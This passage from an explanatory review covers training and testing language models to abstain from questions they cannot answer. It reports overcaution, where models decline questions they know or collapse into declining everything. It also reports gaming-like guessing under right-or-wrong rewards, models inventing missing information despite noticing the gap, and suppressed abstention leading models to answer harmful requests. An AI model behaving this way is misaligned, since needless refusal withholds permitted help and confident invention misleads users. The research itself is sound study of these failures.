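Newer tools combine such variants during extraction. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a knowledge base built this way, with a record of the decisions to merge or separate names. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) makes the method available for any subject and almost any model. Its largest reported run, on Germany, ended after 6.3 days with 223,237 triples about 29,423 entities. Giordano and colleagues also extracted facts about San Francisco from Gemma 4, and got about 63,900 in Spanish but only 51,200 in English. They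 describe the output as a lower bound on what a model holds, because different prompts can bring out different facts.

### Could anyone declare part of a model complete?

For a language model, "complete" could mean two things, and the evidence supports neither as a general claim.

Calling an extracted list complete could mean, as it does for Razniewski and colleagues, that it contains every true fact of some kind. Nobody can assume this of GPTKB, given its 75% accuracy and the large gaps between runs. It could also mean that the list contains everything the model would answer if asked. Proving that would require testing every possible wording, and the repeated runs show that one pass misses a great deal.

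A tester could make a narrower claim by asking a model for the capital of every country on an official list. If every answer was right, the test would support a claim about the model's recall of capitals, at least for the wording tested. That claim would remain valid as long as the developer left the model unchanged, whereas volunteers can edit Wikidata at any time.

But it would not replace a completeness assertion, which lets a system treat a missing entry as "no". A query for the capital of Norlandia, a made-up country, returns nothing from a complete table of capitals, while a model that knows every real capital may still invent one. The tester could use the official list to reject Norlandia, but then the answer would come from the list, and the model would only interpret the question.

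### The training cutoff as a date stamp

Mays wanted a database to warn users when a ship's recorded position was too old to trust. This required a date for each entry and a rule for how quickly each kind of fact changes. A language model has only one date for everything it learned, the training cutoff, which is when its training text ends.

Hu and colleagues counted the years mentioned in the original GPTKB and found that mentions dropped sharply after 2023, in line with GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff. A system given its cutoff and today's date could flag a question about last week's election.

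Many questions give no such clue. In 2021, Kim and colleagues gave "Who is the current monarch of the UK?" as an example of an answerable question, with the answer Elizabeth II. Charles III succeeded her in September 2022, but a model whose training ended before then would still answer "Elizabeth II". To flag that answer as possibly outdated, the model would need both its cutoff date and the information that monarchs change, unlike birthplaces.

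A model may well have learned which kinds of fact change, so it could supply the rule that Mays had to leave for future work. It cannot supply the new fact, but a system can find that by searching recent documents, as long as it also checks their dates.

### Comparing the techniques

Chow's rule and the Good-Turing estimate, in the last two rows of the table, are the easiest techniques to transfer because they don't need a readable list.

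| Technique | What it needs | Counterpart for a language model | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing questions outside a fixed set | A database and a defined set of answerable questions | None in the parameters; the model can interpret the wording | GROUNDER ran for about two years, but Wu gives no accuracy figures | Carries over only with an external source |
| Checking a question against a schema | A list of tables, columns or relations | None, unless the prompt contains a schema | Llama 3.3 recognised nearly all missing columns when its prompt listed the real ones | Carries over only with an external source |
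| Restating the question for approval | A clear interpretation of the question | The model can write the restatement | GROUNDER used it, but nobody measured how many errors it caught | Carries over, but reveals only misreadings |
| Checking presumptions | Records or text to check them against | The model can list them; documents must confirm them | With web search, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 31% of true presumptions about cancer and 76% of those about Wikidata facts | Carries over only with an external source, and still makes many errors |
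| Treating a missing fact as false | A complete source and no other source of answers | Retrieved text, if the model adds nothing to it | Models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, so they were not confined to it | Carries over only with an external source known to be complete |
| Listing the contents | A store that a program can read from end to end | Repeated questioning | Two runs on Babylon shared about a third of their entity names | Does not carry over; gives only a partial list |
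| Asserting completeness | A list in which absence has a meaning | None | Repeated extraction keeps producing new facts, and models can invent answers outside what they know | Does not carry over |
| Flagging out-of-date facts | A date for each entry and a rule for how fast it changes | One training cutoff, plus what the model has learned about change | Years mentioned in GPTKB drop sharply after the cutoff | Carries over only with an external source |
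| Declining below a confidence threshold | A score that ranks answers by risk | Word probabilities, agreement between answers, hidden states | These detect many errors but often miss those caused by strong associations | Carries over |
| Estimating gaps from singletons | Counts of how often each item appears | Counts of facts in the training data | False statements increased with the singleton rate in small models | Carries over for classes of facts, not for single questions |

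## How can a language model be trained to abstain?

Training a system to decline unanswerable database questions is fairly simple because the right response depends only on the database. For a language model, the right response to an ordinary factual question also depends on what the model has learned. One model may have learned the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, while another has not. Training both to answer "Punta Gorda" teaches the first to state a fact and the second to guess. If the training answer is "I don't know" instead, the first model learns to abstain on a question it could have answered. Developers therefore have to measure what a model has learned before they can write its training examples.

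### Labelling questions as known or unknown

The basic method is to ask the model each training question several times, label the question known or unknown according to how often the model is right, and fine-tune the model to answer the known questions and decline the others. Studies differ in how often the model must be right for a question to count as known. If a model answers the Toledo District question correctly in seven attempts out of ten and names the wrong town in the other three, one study might label the question known and another might label it unknown.

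In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each question only once. If it correctly answers "Punta Gorda", the training example gives that answer followed by "I am sure". If it names another town, the example still gives the right answer but ends with "I am unsure". The model therefore also trains on facts it may not know, but Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the examples, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this does little harm.

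Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, ask the model each question ten times and count it as known only if all ten answers are right. The Toledo question fails this test, so the model learns to decline it. By Chow's rule, declining a question with a 70% chance of a right answer is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times the reward for a right one (0.7/0.3). Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a much more lenient version of the recipe for comparison, which labelled a question unknown only if all 256 answers they collected were wrong.

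Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of using labels from another model. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on trivia questions three times, once each with labels measured on Llama itself, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. The table gives the results as shares of all test questions. Llama knew 45% of these questions by the ten-out-of-ten standard.

| Source of the labels | Answered correctly | Unknown and declined | Known but declined | Answered wrongly |
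|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Mistral | 18% | 51% | 28% | 3% |
| Baichuan2 | 9% | 53% | 36% | 2% |

When trained on Baichuan2's labels, Llama refused to answer most of the questions it knew. Part of the reason is that the other models' training sets marked more questions as unknown, which would make any model decline more often. The experiment does not separate this effect from the harm done by labels that contradict what Llama knows.

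### Reducing over-abstention

Even with its own labels, Llama declined about 43% of the questions it knew (19 of the 45 percentage points). Cheng and colleagues reduced this with preference training, which gives the model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The right answer was preferred to "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer for unknown ones. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, while the share correctly declined fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The total of the two rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. It was 66.9% when the researchers only instructed the original model to admit what it did not know.

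Preference training had a lower combined score than plain fine-tuning (66.5% versus 69.9%) on real search queries from Natural Questions, which neither version had trained on. The instruction scored 61.5%. Most of these queries were unknown to Llama, so a model that declined more had an advantage.

R-Tuning's results on unfamiliar subjects were also mixed. Zhang and colleagues scored models by average precision, which is high when a model's right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. On new subjects in one dataset, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 with R-Tuning, up from 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, down from 78.1. Their models declined 87–99% of questions about false premises and invented concepts, but those tests contain no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

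### How ordinary reinforcement learning weakens abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No response has to be written in advance. Developers widely use this method to improve reasoning, usually with a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Such a score rewards guessing, as a test does when it gives wrong answers and blanks the same mark.

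Wei and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions from CRAG, a factual question set, when given retrieved text. It declined 7.7% of them before training and 0.2% after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The share it answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, but it still answered 39.5% wrongly.

Training with a right-or-wrong reward can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration error (roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy) grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

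In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 67.5%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer fell from 9.4% to 4.4%. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, which found that models trained by reinforcement learning invent missing conditions to complete an answer.

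### A separate reward for declining

TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which puts Chow's threshold at 1/2. More generally, if declining earns *a* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right pays when

*p* > (1 + *a*)/2.

Wei and colleagues tried four values of *a* with Llama 3.1 8B. Setting *a* to −1 gives the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

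| Points for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining, *a*, from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered the right ones by 3.7 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but their overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, which gives no credit for abstaining. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with *a* = 0.5 would outscore the one trained with *a* = 0 by about 52 to 49.

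The method also doesn't require labelling questions in advance. Training compares each response with the average score of a group of responses to the same question. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If most of the answers are right, the abstentions score below average and become less likely. The incentive to abstain therefore changes as the model learns. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for declining questions that they had labelled unknown before training, the overall score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to outdated labels.

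TruthRL transferred fairly well to three datasets not used in training. Again with retrieved text, Llama's wrong answers on these datasets fell from 58% to 19% on average, and its right answers rose from 34% to 40%. The version trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered about half the questions correctly and half wrongly. When Qwen2.5 7B had to answer from memory, TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% across all four datasets, but also reduced its right answers by nearly a fifth, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

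Fine-tuning on questions labelled known or unknown can transfer badly to school mathematics problems. In one test, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems before this fine-tuning. Afterwards, it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. Llama trained with TruthRL solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> points and a wrong one loses *q*<sup>2</sup> points. A model that is 90% confident gains 0.99 points if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong.

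The average reward is highest when *q* equals the true probability *p*. It is then

*p*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>] − (1 − *p*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = *p*<sup>2</sup>.

Because *p*<sup>2</sup> increases with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Not every reward that encourages honest confidence has this effect. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an honest answer with *p* = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

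The expected reward, *p*<sup>2</sup>, is never negative, so a model that reports its confidence accurately would gain nothing from an option to decline for 0 points, however unlikely its answer is to be right. A developer who wants the model to abstain must add a confidence threshold after training, and the threshold works only if the model's confidence remains accurate on new questions.

On HotpotQA, the model was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% compared with 63.0%), and its calibration error was much lower (0.03 compared with 0.37). On the six unfamiliar datasets, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained model, but its calibration error was still 0.21. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model could therefore still give many answers that had a much lower chance of being right. In a separate experiment with mathematics training,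 adding a short stage of ordinary fine-tuning at the start improved calibration on unfamiliar questions but lowered accuracy on them from 47.8% to 43.8%.

### Abstain-R1: explaining what is missing

A bare "I don't know" does not help a user fix a question. Abstain-R1 also rewards the model for identifying the problem. For example, one test question defines *x* and asks for *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y* without defining *y*. A useful reply would point out that *y* is missing.

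Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable mathematics problems. A small language model compared each explanation with a reference. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Problem | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declines with right explanation | Declines with wrong explanation |
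|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model cannot solve a problem but could correctly explain what is missing if the problem is unanswerable. A guess earns 0. If *u* is the probability that the problem is unanswerable, declining earns *u* − (1 − *u*) = 2*u* − 1 on average, so declining is better only when *u* is above 1/2. If the model is instead certain to be right whenever the problem is answerable, a guess earns 1 − *u* on average, and declining is better only when *u* is above 2/3. When a problem is clearly answerable but too hard for the model, declining earns −1 and guessing earns 0, so the reward encourages guessing on hard problems.

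The researchers tested the model on about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. It declined 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 9.4%, and also gave a correct explanation for 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but the version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 points higher. It declined 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%. Only part of this is over-abstention, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong.

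The gains were smaller on two unfamiliar tests. The share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other. Much of the improvement on the main test did not require training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and explained 44.4% correctly.

Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 46.1%.

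### GracefulRL: declining problems that are too hard

GracefulRL trains a model to decline answerable problems that it cannot solve, a case that Abstain-R1 penalizes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for success, *t* for a safe alternative such as declining, and 0 for an error. An attempt has a higher expected reward than declining if its chance of success exceeds *t*. The training problems all have answers, so the model has to learn which ones it cannot solve.

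Standard reinforcement learning often failed with this reward. In a maze where the program could find the exit or walk to an easily reached safe square, it learned to always walk to the safe square when *t* was 0.3 or higher. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics with *t* = 0.4 ended up declining every training problem. Once a model declines almost every time, nearly all its responses to a problem earn the same reward, so training has almost no differences in reward to learn from and cannot correct the mistake. TruthRL avoided this collapse with an equivalent reward, and Arora and colleagues accept that the danger depends on the model and the task.

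Their solution is to maximize a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *t*) log P(right) + *t* log(1 − P(wrong)).

As right answers become rare, the first logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to find them stays strong.

This objective is more lenient than the threshold rule. Suppose a share *s* of the model's attempts at a problem succeed. The best policy is to attempt the problem every time if *s* is at least *t*, and otherwise just often enough for wrong answers to make up 1 − *t* of all responses. With *t* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, the model should attempt the problem half the time, whereas under the original reward it should always decline.

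Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with five instructions, from "always attempt an answer" (threshold *t* = 0) to "avoid guessing" (*t* = 0.8). On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of responses and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of responses could have been right at *t* = 0, so the model lost about one in seven of its right answers. About two-thirds of the answers it still gave were right, below the 80% that the threshold would suggest.

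Across the mathematics tests, GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and a confidence threshold. It also transferred to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions from many fields, the cautious setting scored 0.677 in abstention F1, against 0.590 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. Less cautious settings scored lower, with 0.472 at *t* = 0.2.

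Caution can even improve success when a task has several steps. In Minesweeper, the model lost if it hit a mine, won if it cleared the board, and earned the intermediate reward if it survived without finishing. Training with *t* = 0.5 raised the model's win rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced its loss rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves left the model with boards that were easier to finish.

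### AbstentionOPSD: training on one problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that the reasoning model Qwen3 4B identified the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions as it worked through them, but went on to invent an answer in 42.7% of those cases.

Li and Gu trained the model on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the price per minute after the 16th minute but omits the initial price. A frozen copy of the model received the same problem with an added instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The model being trained wrote 32 responses without the instruction. Training moved the model's probabilities for each word towards those the frozen copy gave for the same text. After ten updates, they tested the model on 744 questions about mathematics, history and science.

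| Qwen3 4B | Answerable questions solved | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| With the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 1.2% | 83.4% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

Training on the single problem produced the most abstention, but also the most over-abstention and the largest loss of accuracy. Its overall accuracy, counting correct abstentions, was 86.6%, almost the same as the 86.0% from training on 672 unanswerable problems. The mixed set did worse because the model and its copy already agreed about most of the answerable problems, so the model learned little from them.

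Overall accuracy after training on six other unanswerable problems ranged from 66.7% to 83.9%, depending on the problem, compared with 66.9% for the original model. When Li and Gu restored the missing price in the payphone problem, the benefit disappeared. Training on short templates about missing information, without any mathematics, raised accuracy to 80.7% on average. Training on the payphone problem also nearly tripled the abstention rate on unanswerable graduate-level science questions, to 72.5%.

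After training, the model answered 4.5% of the questions for which it had recognised that information was missing, down from 42.7%. Its ability to detect missing information did not improve. A probe of its hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. These results fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the signal to abstain is often present but too weak to prevent an answer.

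The method works only if the model already abstains more when told it may. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 1.7-billion-parameter one did better with the instruction than with the training. The tests use questions that lack necessary information, so they do not show whether the model would abstain when it lacks a fact, such as somebody's birthday. Li and Gu warn that longer training increases over-abstention on hard science questions, where the model can mistake its own lack of knowledge for a missing premise.

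### Effects on refusing harmful requests

Abstention and the refusal of harmful requests may partly share an internal mechanism. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They found a pattern in the models' hidden states common to three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics or false premises.

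Strengthening this pattern made the models decline 88–93% of ordinary trivia questions that they would otherwise have answered. They mostly cited missing information or a false premise, whereas strengthening a separate pattern for safety refusals made them cite harm. Weakening the abstention pattern made the models answer more unanswerable questions, but it also made them respond to between 72 and 100 of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had previously refused. A random change of the same size had little effect. Removing the overlap between the two patterns weakened the effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it in any.

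Lim and colleagues changed the models' hidden states while the models were running and did not train them, so the result does not show that abstention training affects safety. The danger they found comes from suppressing abstention, whereas the methods described here strengthen it. Li and Gu checked one such case, Qwen3 4B trained on the payphone problem. It refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8% before training, and still refused none of the harmless ones. The test had only 128 requests, so the increase may be due to chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning does suppress abstention, but neither study tested whether it also makes models refuse fewer harmful requests.

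## How should abstention be tested?

TruthRL halved Llama's mistakes compared with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, but it also slightly lowered the share of right answers. An accuracy score counts only right answers, so by that measure TruthRL did slightly worse.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, the first always guesses and is right one time in ten, while the second always declines.

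| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 | −44 |
| Declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 60 |

The guessing model has higher accuracy, although it has no extra knowledge. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model scores far lower than the other model. The two would tie at a penalty of one-ninth of a point, because the four points from lucky answers would offset the penalty for 36 mistakes.

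Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats declining to answer on every test that marks answers only as right or wrong, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

They also found a real pair of models like the invented ones. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini began to guess and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower score on the ordinary test had come from declining to answer.

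Most of the influential tests mark answers only as right or wrong. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing invented facts could earn 5 or 6. Separate hallucination tests exist, but they doubt that adding more would change much while developers choose models by their headline accuracy.

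Some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, report calibration error as well as accuracy, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests and adding the scoring rule to each question, such as 0.75 points for declining. They call this an open rubric. An ordinary test has a closed rubric, which gives the model no information about the penalty for a mistake.

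One experiment used SimpleQA to test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. A model answered each question twice, independently. It gave the first answer if it judged that the two agreed, and otherwise declined to answer. When the rubric set no penalty for errors, the model instead chose the better of its two answers, because declining could not raise its score.

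The table gives average points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

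The check lowered every model's score on the ordinary accuracy test by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected it. With an open rubric, the check raised every score. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt raised all four models' scores at that penalty, with Grok 4's rising from 2 to 22.

The small gains in the "open rubric, no penalty" column come from choosing the better of two answers, so they are not evidence that declining to answer improves accuracy. They show only that a system can stop declining when told that errors are not penalized.

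### Objections to stated penalties

People rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks for a lift's weight limit expects the system to take into account that a mistake could be dangerous. A model might follow stated penalties well and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use, and only a closed rubric can test for that. The stated-penalty scheme also doesn't provide for hedged answers such as "I'd guess 1912, but please check", which may be more useful than either a flat "1912" or "I don't know".

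A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have estimated its chance of being right badly, or estimated it well but failed to apply the threshold. A tester can tell these apart by asking for the model's confidence and checking whether its decisions to answer or abstain match.

High penalties for wrong answers can rank a useless system first. Without the check, a program that declined every SimpleQA question would have outscored all four models at the higher penalties, where they scored below zero. TrustSQL's penalty score had the same weakness. Such a ranking is right for someone who would lose that much from an error, but it doesn't show which model knows the most.

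A sensible rule for scoring a test may be a poor reward for training. The maze program that Arora and colleagues trained went only to the safe square when the reward for going there was too high, but almost stopped going there when the reward was 0.1.

### Questions with no answer as posed

Abstention needs separate tests for questions that leave out necessary information and questions whose answers a model may not have learned. If a question gives a medicine's dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, nobody can work out how much to give, so every model should decline or ask for the weight. Whether a model should decline to name the capital of Toledo District depends on what it has learned. A model may handle missing information well and still invent answers it hasn't learned.

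In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) focused on questions like the one about the dog. They reviewed 82 datasets and used 20 to build a test with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. They sorted these questions by six reasons for abstaining. The examples below are invented.

| Reason | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
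| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail would not help | What did Homer look like? |
| False premise | The question assumes something false | Which Olympic medals did Einstein win? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the current prime minister of Japan? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is tea better than coffee? |
| Underspecified context | The information supplied leaves out a necessary detail | A train leaves at noon and travels 200 km. When does it arrive? |
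| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things | When did the war end? |

The test also contains answerable questions, to catch models that decline too often. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from three existing tests, choosing ones that give information before the final question, and paired each with a copy that leaves that information out. "A baker makes 96 rolls and sells 50. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A model that always answers or always declines therefore fails at least one question in each pair. The copies are always shorter, though, so a model could in principle pick them out by length.

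A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It counted replies that said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty, added caveats or pointed out what was missing. Its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may come from the judge's errors.

The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

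### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

In the best-known result from AbstentionBench, two existing reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it.

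When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems but became no better at abstaining, and on one set of unanswerable word problems it became worse. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Li and Gu's later findings on Qwen3 4B agree with this.

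Tülu 3's developers released copies of the model from each stage of training, and these give a clue to the cause. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences made the model abstain more for most of the six reasons, but less when the context left out a detail. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced abstention. Training with a right-or-wrong reward also reduced abstention in TruthRL's comparison model.

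Two pairs of models are too few to show that all reasoning training has this effect. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the team varied its reasoning effort. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain, without significantly increasing abstention on answerable questions, so part of the failure comes from how the models interpret their task.

### Facts that a particular model may lack

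AbstentionBench offers little evidence about whether a model would decline to answer when it has never learned a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions with short, documented answers, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently of their developers.

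A program wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It removed ambiguous questions and tried the rest on models from several laboratories to make sure the questions were hard. Models have no search tools during the test. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and states that declining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical penalty.

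A second language model sorts each reply into one of four grades. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with each grade, in that order, then

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it failed to answer correctly, which includes those it declined or answered only partially. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and never declines, has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

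Jackson and colleagues also calculate an overall score, 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), which uses a penalty of 1. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis published rates for newer models on a revised test of 3,000 questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. It also gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

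### Reading the rate beside accuracy

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. The table shows four models from Jackson and colleagues' first round of tests. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate, and the final column leaves out partially correct answers. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its accuracy and its overall score of 4.8.

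| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but more than half of its answers were wrong. It could answer very few of the questions, and it declined most of the others. A reader had less reason to trust its answers than those from Claude 4.1 Opus.

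The same calculation helps with the newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives an overall score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. If *A* is a model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, both as fractions, the score divided by 100 is *A* − *h*(1 − *A*). Solving for *A* gives

*A* = (score/100 + *h*)/(1 + *h*).

Carbon must therefore have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. The 50% rate for Opus corresponds to a wrong answer on about one question in six. Carbon scores higher when one point is deducted for each wrong answer, but Opus would score higher if the deduction were less than about half a point.

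Argon had the lowest rate on the list, 4%, but was not among the top three for overall score. The third-place model scored 46, so Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September 2026, when the earlier version was still in use, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A program that declined every question would have had a rate of 0%.

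A lower hallucination rate is an improvement if accuracy doesn't fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's own announcement gave much lower figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that early versions of the announcement listed rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, and that OpenAI then changed these to 9.4% and 2%. Both companies' figures show a large improvement, but readers can't compare the percentages without knowing which questions each company used and what it divided by.

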